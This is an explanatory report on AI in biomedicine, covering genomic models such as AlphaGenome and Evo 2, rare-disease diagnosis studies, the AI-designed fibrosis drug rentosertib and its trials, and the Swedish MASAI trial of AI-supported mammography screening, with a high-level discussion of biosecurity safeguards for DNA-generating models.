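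Avsec and colleagues list several weaknesses in AlphaGenome. It still has trouble with control regions more than 100,000 DNA letters from the gene they control, even though these fit within its window. It predicts a gene's overall activity well but is less reliable on how that activity differs between tissues. The team has not tested it on whole personal genomes, where earlier models of this type did badly. One likely reason is that these models are trained on reference sequences, with few examples of how people's DNA differs. AlphaGenome also cannot predict someone's height or risk of diabetes, because such traits depend on many genes, on development and on the environment.

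### Evo 2 and the grammar of DNA

Evo 2 learned from DNA sequences alone, with no laboratory measurements. It works like a large language model, but it predicts the next letter of DNA instead of the next word. *Foundation models in plant molecular biology*, a review, reports that Evo 2's largest version has 40 billion weights and that it trained on more than 9.3 trillion letters from all the main branches of life. Like AlphaGenome, Evo 2 can process a million letters at once.

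For each position, the model gives a probability to each of the four letters, based on the letters before it. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the likelihood of the whole. Since the product is extremely small, researchers add up logarithms instead:

log *P*(sequence) = Σᵢ log *P*(letter *i* | all earlier letters)

The harm score is the difference between two such sums:

score = log *P*(sequence with the variant) − log *P*(reference sequence)

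Suppose the model gives the usual letter, A, a probability of 0.9 and the patient's letter, G, a probability of 0.01. The swap contributes ln(0.01 ÷ 0.9), or about −4.5. Later letters also contribute, because their probabilities depend on the letters before them.

A very negative score suggests harm because natural selection keeps harmful mutations rare, so a model trained on genomes learns to assign them low probabilities. But a letter can be unusual without being harmful. Selection also acts only weakly on diseases that begin after people have had their children, so the genomes contain less evidence about those. And the score doesn't show which tissue a variant affects or how, which AlphaGenome is designed to predict.

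The best-known test of Evo 2 used *BRCA1*, a gene in which harmful variants greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 beat every other model tested on the gene's non-coding variants, including models built specifically for splicing. Researchers also trained a small classifier on Evo 2's embeddings, the numbers the network computes internally for a piece of DNA. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 on *BRCA1*, which means it would rank a random harmful variant above a random harmless one 95% of the time.

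Even a classifier with a score this high raises many false alarms, because harmful variants are rare. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.95 might catch 88% of harmful variants and wrongly flag 12% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 variants of which 10 were harmful, it would flag about 9 harmful ones and 119 harmless ones. *BRCA1* is also among the most studied human genes, and most genes have far fewer known examples for training a classifier.

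### Designing DNA, and the risk of misuse

Evo 2 predicts the next letter of DNA, so it can also write new sequences, much as a chatbot writes text. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, a 2025 critique, objected that nobody had built any of its generated genomes and tested them in living cells, and that many tests of the model might only measure how well it recalls sequences similar to its training data. The first objection is now out of date. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a post marking the model's first year, describes a working bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, as one of the first AI-designed organisms validated by experiments. The developers hope that such viruses could treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

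A model that can design useful biological sequences might also help someone design harmful ones. A narrow model can pose this risk without general intelligence, so a pause that covered only general-purpose models would leave it in place. AlphaGenome raises less concern because it predicts measurements on human and mouse DNA and doesn't write sequences itself.

Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that when researchers asked the model for such viruses, it produced only random DNA. The result is encouraging, but it applies only to the model as released. Evo 2 is fully open, so its developers can't withdraw copies or control how other people modify them. Leaving out data probably makes misuse harder without ruling it out. It also makes the model less useful to people working on vaccines and treatments for the missing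 viruses.

Other protections lie outside the model. A genetic sequence is harmless until someone makes it, which takes materials, equipment and skill. Many companies that sell made-to-order DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences, although few countries require them to. A developer can also keep a model on its own servers, where it can vet users and monitor requests. But restricting access this way makes it harder for outside scientists to study or improve the model, and openness is a large part of Evo 2's value to them.

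### Diagnosing rare diseases

About 350 million people live with a rare disease, according to an estimate in Qazinform's *AI tool explores DNA’s dark regions for clues to rare disorders*. Many of these diseases are caused by one or two genetic variants, so they are better suited to AI than conditions such as diabetes. Sequencing already diagnoses many cases, but roughly half of patients still have no diagnosis after extensive tests.

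In an early test of AlphaGenome on such patients, more than 100 scientists worked on 29 unsolved cases at a Mayo Clinic event in 2025, Qazinform reports. Some patients had one damaged copy of a gene that causes disease only when both copies are damaged, and the scientists used AlphaGenome to look for the second fault in non-coding DNA. They diagnosed six patients, all with existing methods. AlphaGenome helped them choose variants for further study but didn't directly produce a confirmed diagnosis.

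Researchers have tried popEVE on many more people. This model, from Harvard Medical School and collaborators, scores variants that change a protein. Older models could rank variants within one gene but couldn't compare variants across genes, so the worst variant in an unimportant gene might look as bad as a moderately harmful one in a vital gene. *Deep generative modeling of the human proteome*, the preprint on popEVE, describes how the model starts with scores based on evolution and adjusts them using variants seen in UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers. If many volunteers carry apparently damaging changes in a gene, people can probably live without it, so popEVE lowers the scores for that gene.

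The team applied popEVE to about 30,000 patients with severe developmental disorders and found 123 genes that nobody had previously linked to these disorders. LabMedica's *Artificial Intelligence Model Could Accelerate Rare Disease Diagnosis* says that the model gave "diagnostic insights" in about a third of cases. These are not confirmed diagnoses, and doctors need evidence from more patients and laboratory work before they can rely on a newly suspected gene. BioNews' *AI model predicts rare disease causing genetic variants* reports 98% accuracy for popEVE, but given LabMedica's figure, that can't be the share of the 30,000 patients for whom it found the cause. Scientific Frontline's *New Artificial Intelligence Model Could Speed Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2025) mentions "several" confirmed diagnoses by a doctor in Barcelona who used the model.

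popEVE may also help with a bias in genetic databases, which hold mostly people of European descent. Doctors treat a variant that is missing from the databases as suspicious, but it may simply be common in a population that few researchers have sampled. In BIST's *AI learns from the tree of life to support rare disease diagnosis*, one of popEVE's developers, Jonathan Frazer, says that the model helps to correct this. Evolutionary evidence comes from other species, so it should apply equally to everyone. The human half of the method is less neutral, because UK Biobank's volunteers are also mostly of European descent, and tests by independent groups in Africa or South Asia would be more convincing than the developers' own.

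The most reliable count of diagnoses comes from a study of a general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes the study, conducted with Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard and published in *NEJM AI* in June 2026. For each of 376 cases that specialists had failed to solve, the researchers gave the model the patient's symptoms and a filtered list of variants and asked for the most plausible genetic cause, with reasons. At least two team members reviewed every candidate. The researchers counted a diagnosis only after a certified laboratory had confirmed the variant and doctors had told the family.

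Doctors reached a diagnosis in 18 cases (4.8%): 10 of 100 neurodevelopmental cases, 4 of 61 neuromuscular cases, 2 of 15 early psychosis cases and 2 of 200 sudden unexpected deaths. In one of the psychosis cases, the model flagged a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 as a possible sign that a piece of the chromosome was missing. The deletion wasn't in the list of variants, but further sequencing confirmed it.

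Seven of the 18 diagnoses had already been made elsewhere but were missing from the records the team used, which leaves 11 new ones, or 2.9%. The study had no comparison group, so part of the gain may have come from looking again with newer knowledge. Other studies that reanalysed heavily reviewed cases also solved a few per cent more. The researchers did not measure how much time the model saved or how many false leads the specialists had to check.

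Even so, this may be the clearest benefit within reach in genetics. Several of the variants were already listed as harmful in public databases, but nobody had gone back to check. Catherine Brownstein, one of the Boston researchers, says that "the bottleneck is time". The study used a 2025 model, well behind the frontier. Hospitals need a controlled comparison with ordinary reanalysis, better-connected records and enough staff to check the leads, none of which requires more capable AI.

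### From a diagnosis to a treatment

One of the 18 patients, Kyra, first showed muscle weakness at nine and was using a wheelchair and a ventilator by 13. About a week before she turned 28, she was diagnosed with a form of myofibrillar myopathy, in which abnormal proteins build up in the muscles. OpenAI doesn't describe a treatment, but reports that the diagnosis brought her some closure.

Her experience is common. NDTV's *China's New AI Tool Can Screen Your DNA For Rare Diseases* cites a 2025 study of 1,452 Korean families in which sequencing produced a diagnosis for 46.2%. The result influenced medical care in 18.5% of the diagnosed cases, or about 124 families, one in twelve of those tested. A diagnosis can also end the round of tests and help parents learn the risk for their next child, but better software for finding variants can't by itself make more diseases treatable.

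Avsec and colleagues suggest that AlphaGenome could speed up the design of antisense drugs, which are short synthetic strands that stick to a patient's RNA and can correct faulty splicing. The model would predict how each candidate drug would change splicing. Nusinersen, which American regulators approved in 2016 for the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy, works by changing how cells splice a gene. Someone would still have to make the drug, show that it is safe and find enough patients to test it on, which is hard when a harmful variant occurs in only one family.

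## Rentosertib: an AI-designed drug in clinical trials

A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and AI has so far shortened mainly the early part. One example is rentosertib, a pill for a fatal lung disease. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The first patient in a phase 3 trial took a dose in September 2026. Insilico Medicine (2026) calls this the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug made with generative AI, which produces new text, images or, in this case, molecules.

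### Choosing the target

The disease is idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason. Most patients are over 60, and without treatment about half die within two or three years. American regulators approved nintedanib and pirfenidone for it in 2014 and nerandomilast in 2025. These drugs slow the disease but do not reverse it.

Before designing a drug, a company has to choose a target, the protein the drug will act on. If it chooses badly, it may not find out until phase 2, after years of work. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico chose its target. Insilico gave PandaOmics, its software for ranking targets, data on gene activity in patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and text from papers, grant applications and trial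 records. Several algorithms scored each gene on different evidence, such as its neighbours in the protein network and whether it was likely to drive the changes in diseased tissue.

The researchers themselves also narrowed the search to kinases, enzymes that control other proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them. They set filters for novelty and for proteins that a small molecule can block. A kinase called TNIK ranked first.

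Treating IPF by blocking TNIK was a new idea, but Ren and colleagues cite earlier work that connects TNIK with several of the signalling pathways behind fibrosis, and chemists had already made molecules that block it. The phase 3 trial's lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, therefore goes too far in saying that TNIK "had never previously been linked to fibrosis".

To test PandaOmics, Insilico trained it on data from before a certain date and checked whether it could predict which targets drug companies later pursued. The test is sensible but limited, because companies follow fashions and many of the targets they pursue never lead to a successful drug. A program could therefore do well on it without being any better at finding targets that help patients.

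### Designing the molecule

Crystallographers had already published TNIK's structure, so the project didn't have to rely on a prediction from AlphaFold. Like other kinases, TNIK has a pocket for ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate group. A drug that sits in the pocket keeps ATP out. But many kinases have similar pockets, so a molecule that blocks one may block dozens.

Insilico's researchers gave their design software, Chemistry42, the shape of the pocket and required each molecule to form a hydrogen bond with a particular amino acid in it. The software also favoured molecules with a water-repelling part that could reach into a cavity behind the pocket, because that cavity varies more between kinases than the pocket does. The researchers then chose which of the proposed molecules to make, looking for ones that were new, suitable as drugs and practical to synthesise. Insilico says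 that it typically makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules per project, while conventional projects often involve making thousands.

The first batches bound tightly to TNIK but would have made poor drugs. Liver enzymes broke them down quickly, they interfered with enzymes that clear other medicines from the body, and they hardly dissolved in water. Rentosertib came out of further rounds of design aimed at these faults. Chemists describe how tightly a drug binds by its dissociation constant, *K*, the concentration at which it occupies half of the target molecules. At a concentration *C*, the occupied share is

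occupancy = *C* ÷ (*C* + *K*)

For rentosertib and TNIK, *K* is 4.32 nanomolar, so a concentration ten times as high would occupy about 91% of the TNIK.

At higher concentrations, rentosertib also blocks other kinases, several of which promote fibrosis. This may help patients, but it means that even a successful trial wouldn't prove that PandaOmics had picked the right target, because the benefit might come from blocking the other kinases.

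Rentosertib reduced fibrosis in mice and rats, and a phase 1 trial with 78 healthy volunteers found it safe enough to continue. Getting from choosing the target to naming a candidate drug had taken about 18 months. The review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the usual time at three to five years. Insilico's researchers claim in *AI Meets IPF* that the company now averages 13 months from project start to candidate, compared with 2.5 to 4 years in the industry. Another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development from Empirical Screening*, advises caution about the 18-month figure because it comes from the company itself. The project also had a head start, with a published structure and known inhibitors to compare against. Still, a saving of a year or more seems believable.

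### The phase 2a trial

In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report a phase 2a trial, the early, smaller part of phase 2, with 71 patients in China. They randomly assigned 18 patients to each of three doses of rentosertib (30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day) and 17 to a placebo, for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. Patients could stay on their standard medicines, as *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* notes.

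The trial's main purpose was to check safety. At least one adverse event, which can be anything from a cold to a heart attack, occurred in 72.2% of patients on the lowest dose, 83.3% on each of the two higher doses and 70.6% on placebo. Serious events that doctors attributed to the treatment were uncommon in every group. The side effects that most often led patients to stop treatment were liver toxicity and diarrhoea.

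But only 54 patients took the drug, too few to reveal rarer harms. If rentosertib seriously harmed one patient in 100, there would be about a 58% chance (0.99⁵⁴) of seeing no cases among 54 patients.

Most of the excitement was about a secondary measure, forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It is a few litres in a healthy adult and falls as IPF gets worse. Patients who took 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 ml on average, while those on placebo lost 20.3 ml. *TechBio 3.0* puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 ml. Any gain would be unusual, since the older drugs only slow the loss.

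But the difference may be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval was 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the 60 mg group and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo group, which gives margins of error of about 87.5 and 95.9 ml. The averages are 118.7 ml apart, and the margin of error on that gap is roughly

√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 ml

The true difference could therefore plausibly be anything from −11 to 249 ml, a range that includes no benefit at all.

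Testing three doses also made it more likely that one would look effective by chance. If none of them had any effect, the best of three groups this small would still come out about 35 ml above the true figure on average. Insilico emphasises that the benefit appeared to rise with the dose. A drug that works would usually show this pattern, but with 18 patients in a group it is weak evidence.

Given how much patients varied in this trial, researchers would need about 80 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit of 80 ml. A phase 2 trial of another IPF drug came closer to that size: it included 255 IPF patients and lasted 26 weeks, according to MIMS's *Admilparant shows promise in idiopathic, progressive pulmonary fibrosis* (2025). Xu and colleagues acknowledge the small groups, short follow-up, withdrawals and lack of patients from outside China, according to Buntz (2025),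 in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*. They call for larger and longer trials.

### Phase 3, and the wait before it

The phase 3 trial should give a much clearer answer. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that it will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and compare how fast their lung capacity declines over 52 weeks on rentosertib or placebo. Zuojun Xu expects approval three to four years after the trial starts if things go well, which would be about 2030. That first approval would probably be in China, because American regulators generally want evidence from American patients too.

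The phase 2a trial ended in June 2024, and the first phase 3 patient took the drug in September 2026. This 27-month gap was longer than the 18 months Insilico took to choose the target and design the drug. Between trials, companies typically analyse the results, agree the next trial's design with regulators, manufacture the drug in quantity and raise money. Drug-design software does little to speed up most of this work.

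Nobody has shown convincingly that rentosertib works, so it is not yet a benefit within reach. If it does work, patients won't have to wait for better AI to get it. Even then, it may have trouble finding buyers. Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* points out that the existing drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, are about to lose patent protection and become cheaper, which will make them hard to displace.

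### The record of AI-discovered drugs

The largest published estimate of success rates, summarised in Faster, Please!'s *Must AI cure cancer?*, comes from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Among roughly 100 drug candidates developed with AI, the bank found an overall success rate of about 10%, compared with about 6% historically. The biggest improvements were in phases 1 and 2.

The 10% is probably an estimate made by multiplying the success rates of the separate phases, as overall rates of this kind normally are, rather than a count of approved drugs. Few AI drugs have reached phase 3, and Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* reported in mid-2026 that no drug labelled as AI-discovered was on the market. The size of the improvement also depends on the success rate assumed for ordinary drugs. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* puts that rate at about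 10% for drugs entering trials, which would make AI drugs no better.

A smaller count shows how little data there is for each phase. Jayatunga and colleagues, whose 2024 study AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* cites, found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in phase 1 and 4 of 10 in phase 2. The phase 1 rate of 88% is well above the industry's average, and the phase 2 rate of 40% is about normal. If AI drugs then did as well in phase 3 as other drugs, 57.8% of which succeed according to Teslo, the overall rate would be

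0.88 × 0.40 × 0.58 ≈ 20%

The phase 2 rate is based on only 10 drugs, however, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%. The overall rate could therefore be as low as 6% or nearly as high as 40%. The good phase 1 record is better established, but phase 1 mostly tests safety. Software may be getting better at avoiding toxic or badly absorbed molecules without getting better at choosing targets.

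These counts also depend on what "AI-discovered" means. Goldman Sachs included drugs for which AI found a new use, drugs it designed against familiar targets, and drugs with new targets it proposed. Rentosertib's target and structure both came from AI, which is rare. At the other extreme, Transformer describes people in Silicon Valley crediting AI with a Moderna cancer vaccine because its developers used some machine learning, as nearly all large biomedical projects now do.

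Under the broadest definition of an AI drug, one has already succeeded in phase 3 trials and been approved. In early 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used AI to search for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19 and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis pill. Large randomised trials found that it reduced deaths, and American regulators approved it for COVID-19 in 2022. But doctors were already prescribing baricitinib, so the molecule and some evidence of its safety already existed. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that succeeded in two phase 3 trials in 2025, is harder to classify. Some lists count it as an AI drug, although its designers relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of how a drug binds to its target.

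In 2025, Recursion, which helped build Boltz-2, dropped REC-994, a treatment for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, after early improvements on brain scans did not last. Rentosertib's 12-week result could also fade.

Isomorphic Labs, the co-developer of AlphaFold 3, has perhaps the best structure-prediction software in the industry, but the company has been slow to begin testing drugs in people. In January 2024, it agreed to look for drugs with Eli Lilly and Novartis, and it also has its own projects in cancer and immune disease. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, hoped to start human trials in 2025 and later moved the date to the end of 2026.

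### What faster discovery saves

Suppose discovery and design take three years of a 10-year path, or five years of a 15-year path. If AI halves that time and the rest stays the same, the totals fall to 8.5 and 12.5 years, a saving of 15% to 17%. Goldman Sachs expects AI to save more than that, about three years. Only half of those three years comes from the earliest phase of discovery, and much of the rest depends on recruiting patients and analysing trial data faster.

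A higher success rate would give patients more new drugs, though it wouldn't make any single drug arrive sooner. If 100 candidates enter testing and the success rate rises from 6% to 10%, patients get ten new drugs instead of six. Companies would have to test 10 candidates for each approval, down from about 17, which would save a lot of money. *Quantifying the ROI* (Kulkarni, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that large companies spend an average of $2.67 billion to develop a drug. Deloitte also found that the financial return on AI had not yet appeared at scale.

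The extra drugs would take years to reach patients. If trials and approval take seven years, a better candidate that enters trials in 2027 will become available in 2034.

Drug companies may have more use for a higher success rate than for more drug candidates. In Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, Ben Liu, who runs the drug developer Formation Bio, recalls offering a promising drug to a large company and being told, "We already have more good drugs discovered than we can afford to prosecute." Such a company gains little from software that proposes more molecules. It would gain much more from software that could predict which of its existing candidates will fail in phase 2, but there is still little evidence that AI can do this.

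### Antibiotics and weak sales

AI has done well at the discovery stage for antibiotics. In 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules that they had tested on *E. coli* bacteria, then used it to search about 6,000 known compounds. The search identified halicin, originally a candidate diabetes drug, which killed several kinds of drug-resistant bacteria in the laboratory and cured infected mice. In 2025, MIT researchers reported new molecules designed with generative AI that worked in mice against gonorrhoea and MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. None of these compounds is an approved antibiotic, and even an antibiotic that gets through every trial may not last on the market.

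Whoever pays for the human trials will struggle to earn the money back. Doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve because heavier use makes bacteria resistant sooner. Patients usually take an antibiotic for only a week or two, and older antibiotics are cheap. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic, plazomicin, in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

A different way of paying for antibiotics might have saved Achaogen, but finding them faster would not have. In Britain, the National Health Service pays a fixed annual fee for certain antibiotics, however few doses its hospitals use, so the maker can earn a return while doctors keep the drug in reserve. Britain alone is too small a market to support a new antibiotic, but other countries could adopt the same approach without any advance in AI.

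### Would better drugs mean faster trials?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast of what AI could do for medicine. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. That period begins once there are millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work on its own for weeks, so the forecast isn't about current systems.

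Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that these discoveries depend on talent. He gives the example of CRISPR. Biologists had known about it in bacteria since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He thinks a much larger number of clever researchers, human or artificial, could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He accepts that the need to work with cells and animals limits the pace, and he doubts that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year.

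The obvious objection is that clinical trials are slow. Amodei replies that this is largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. When a drug works very well, the trials can be smaller and approval comes sooner. He points to the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators cleared in nine months.

Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, wrote her critique after Amodei suggested in an interview that trials might one day take a year. She argues that he confuses a drug's chance of success with how long a trial takes. Her main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. A good test in rats already lets scientists predict unusually well which osteoporosis drugs will work, and 83.7% succeed in phase 3. Yet only two are in late-stage development. Researchers have to wait for participants to break bones, so the trials typically need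 10,000 to 16,000 people, last three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion.

Amodei is right that, statistically, a good enough drug could make trials both smaller and shorter. Suppose 2% of the people in a trial would break a bone each year without the drug. If the drug prevents 30% of fractures, a three-year trial needs about 2,300 people per group. If it prevents 90%, a three-year trial needs only about 170 per group, and a one-year trial about 520.

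But very few drugs work that well, and no AI-designed drug has yet done so. A small, short trial also misses rare or delayed harms, which matter in a pill that healthy-looking people will take for decades. The COVID-19 vaccines are a weaker example than they seem, because their main trials each had tens of thousands of volunteers. Those trials finished quickly because the virus was spreading so fast that enough people fell ill within months, and because governments had paid in advance. Trials for osteoporosis or Alzheimer's disease can't be sped up in the same way.

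Slow trials also affect which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a study of cancer research that found blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. Regulators usually accept early signs of benefit in blood cancers, so the trials are shorter. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. If AI improves drug design but trials stay as they are, most of the new drugs may be for diseases that can be tested in short trials.

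One remedy is to use surrogate endpoints, measurements that reliably predict whether patients will benefit. In an osteoporosis trial, researchers could measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. Getting American regulators to accept this took 12 years. Teslo blames the delay on data scattered among companies, a lack of funding and a slow approval process, rather than on the science. She also favours Australia's system for early trials, in which an ethics committee approves most studies and researchers only have to notify the regulator. People in the industry told her that Australian trials start about twice as fast as American ones.

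Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, to approve AI-discovered drugs faster. In the same 2026 essay, Amodei suggests that democracies harmonise their rules for approving medicines. According to Transformer, he and Teslo disagree in that he wants trials to demand less, while she wants more early trials, and faster ones. Her approach would help drug-design models because early trials produce the human data they lack. Most of those models learn from cells and animals, which are often poor guides to what happens in people.

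The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) takes a position between the two. It maintains that a model's prediction is not evidence that a drug helps patients, but argues that the FDA should not force every AI-generated medicine through the old process. It recommends that regulators test whether a model is reliable enough for each decision, such as choosing a dose, and that they develop these tests much faster than they have so far. Teslo and Amodei both want better surrogate endpoints, which companies could start developing now by pooling the trial data they already hold.

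## Breast cancer screening with AI in Sweden

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening in which radiologists used AI to help read the mammograms. They published the final results of the trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), in *The Lancet* in January 2026. No other randomised trial of AI in mammography screening had reported results by then, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

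### Two readers for every mammogram

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every 18 to 24 months. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's images. If they see something suspicious, they recall her for more tests. Two radiologists discuss difficult cases before deciding whether to recall the woman.

The second reading takes a lot of work for a small gain. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one extra cancer for every 2,300 second readings.

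Even when two radiologists read a mammogram, they miss some tumours. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. When researchers re-examined the earlier mammograms, they found highly suspicious signs in about 20% to 30% of interval cancer cases.

### How the software divides the work

The Swedish trial used Transpara, a narrow model from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, including earlier mammograms on which radiologists had overlooked a visible cancer. In the AI group, screening worked like this:

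1. Transpara gave each woman's examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists first read the images without the marks, then switched them on.
4. Radiologists had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

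A radiologist therefore looked at every mammogram and made every decision. Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores because they expected a high score to make a radiologist more alert and a low one to make false alarms less likely.

In their interim report on the first 80,000 women, the 7% of AI-group examinations that scored 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers that radiologists found. The 30,464 examinations with scores from 1 to 7 contained six. But the software also raised many false alarms. Of the 490 women in its top 1%, radiologists recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer.

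### What the trial found

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report the screening results for all the women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, add the interval cancers from two years of follow-up. Converted to rates per 100,000 women, the results are:

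| Per 100,000 women screened | Double reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 496 | 637 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1,447 | 1,455 |
| Readings by radiologists | 207,500 | 115,500 |
| Interval cancers | 176 | 155 |

The reduction in work is the most certain result. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, or 92,000 fewer per 100,000 women. At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, this saves about 1,840 hours, roughly a year's work for one radiologist.

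The rise in cancers found is also well established, with a best estimate of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). False alarms hardly changed. In the interim report, the increase was about 20%. Hernström and colleagues suggest it grew because radiologists got better at working with the software, though the growth could also be chance.

The trial gives only weak evidence that AI reduces interval cancers. Before it began, the researchers decided to accept the AI procedure if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers, because it would save so much work. The estimate was 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the procedure narrowly passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference was about 82 women with AI against 93 without, which could easily be chance. Confirming a true reduction of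 12% would require almost 600,000 women in each group, about 11 times as many as the trial had.

### More cancers found, but how many lives?

Finding more cancers helps women only if some of those cancers would otherwise have done harm. Some tumours grow so slowly that a woman would die of something else before noticing them. Finding such a tumour, which doctors call overdiagnosis, exposes her to surgery or radiotherapy she does not need.

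The counts leave room for it. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI (338 against 262), but only about 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Chance may explain part of the gap. Otherwise, the remaining 65 or so were cancers that ordinary screening would have caught at a later round, or cancers that would never have mattered. The same problem affects sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches:

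sensitivity = found at screening ÷ (found at screening + interval cancers)

Screening detected 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%) with AI and 262 of 355 (73.8%) without it. The difference is statistically significant, but the percentage would also rise if the extra tumours found were all harmless.

The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into the surrounding tissue. The other 23 were in situ, still confined to where they started, and none of that increase was in the low-grade kind that is most likely to be harmless. Radiologists using AI also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the other group. However, the largest increase among the invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* says the results suggest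 "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". That seems likely for many of the women, but the next screening round would be a better test. If AI mostly finds dangerous cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer of them in the AI group next time.

Nobody knows yet whether the AI procedure prevents deaths. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis. Few women die of breast cancer within two years of a screening, so a study of deaths would need many more women or much longer follow-up.

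### Other countries and other software

All the readings took place at one hospital unit, with one make of mammography machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists. Hernström and colleagues note that Swedish radiologists recall few women by international standards. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate.

Results elsewhere vary with the software and how radiologists use it. Hernström and colleagues cite a Swedish and a Hungarian study in which one radiologist with AI found only 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists. The European panel cites two non-randomized studies in which the increases were 17% and 18%. Outside screening, Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had tested it independently. It turned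 out to miss two thirds of cases. A good trial of Transpara is therefore little reason to trust another company's product, and hospitals need to keep checking even a proven product as its maker updates it.

Using existing software better may help more than improving it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian mammograms, compared version 1.7, which the Swedish trial used, with the newer version 2.1. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of the mammograms that came before an interval cancer. The difficulty is distinguishing those women from the many others with the same score, and the paper suggests that the remaining challenge may be how to combine software and radiologists.

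AI-supported screening meets both conditions for a benefit within reach, at least where double reading is normal. It has worked in a large controlled trial, and the remaining steps are longer follow-up, local testing, cost analysis and adoption.

### A general-purpose model in Kenyan clinics

Transpara does only one task, but Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried a general-purpose model on almost any complaint a patient might have. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. The officers use AI Consult, a tool that sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o as they work. It shows a green mark for no concerns, a yellow one for advice, and a red one for a warning that the clinician must read before going on, but the clinician still makes the decision.

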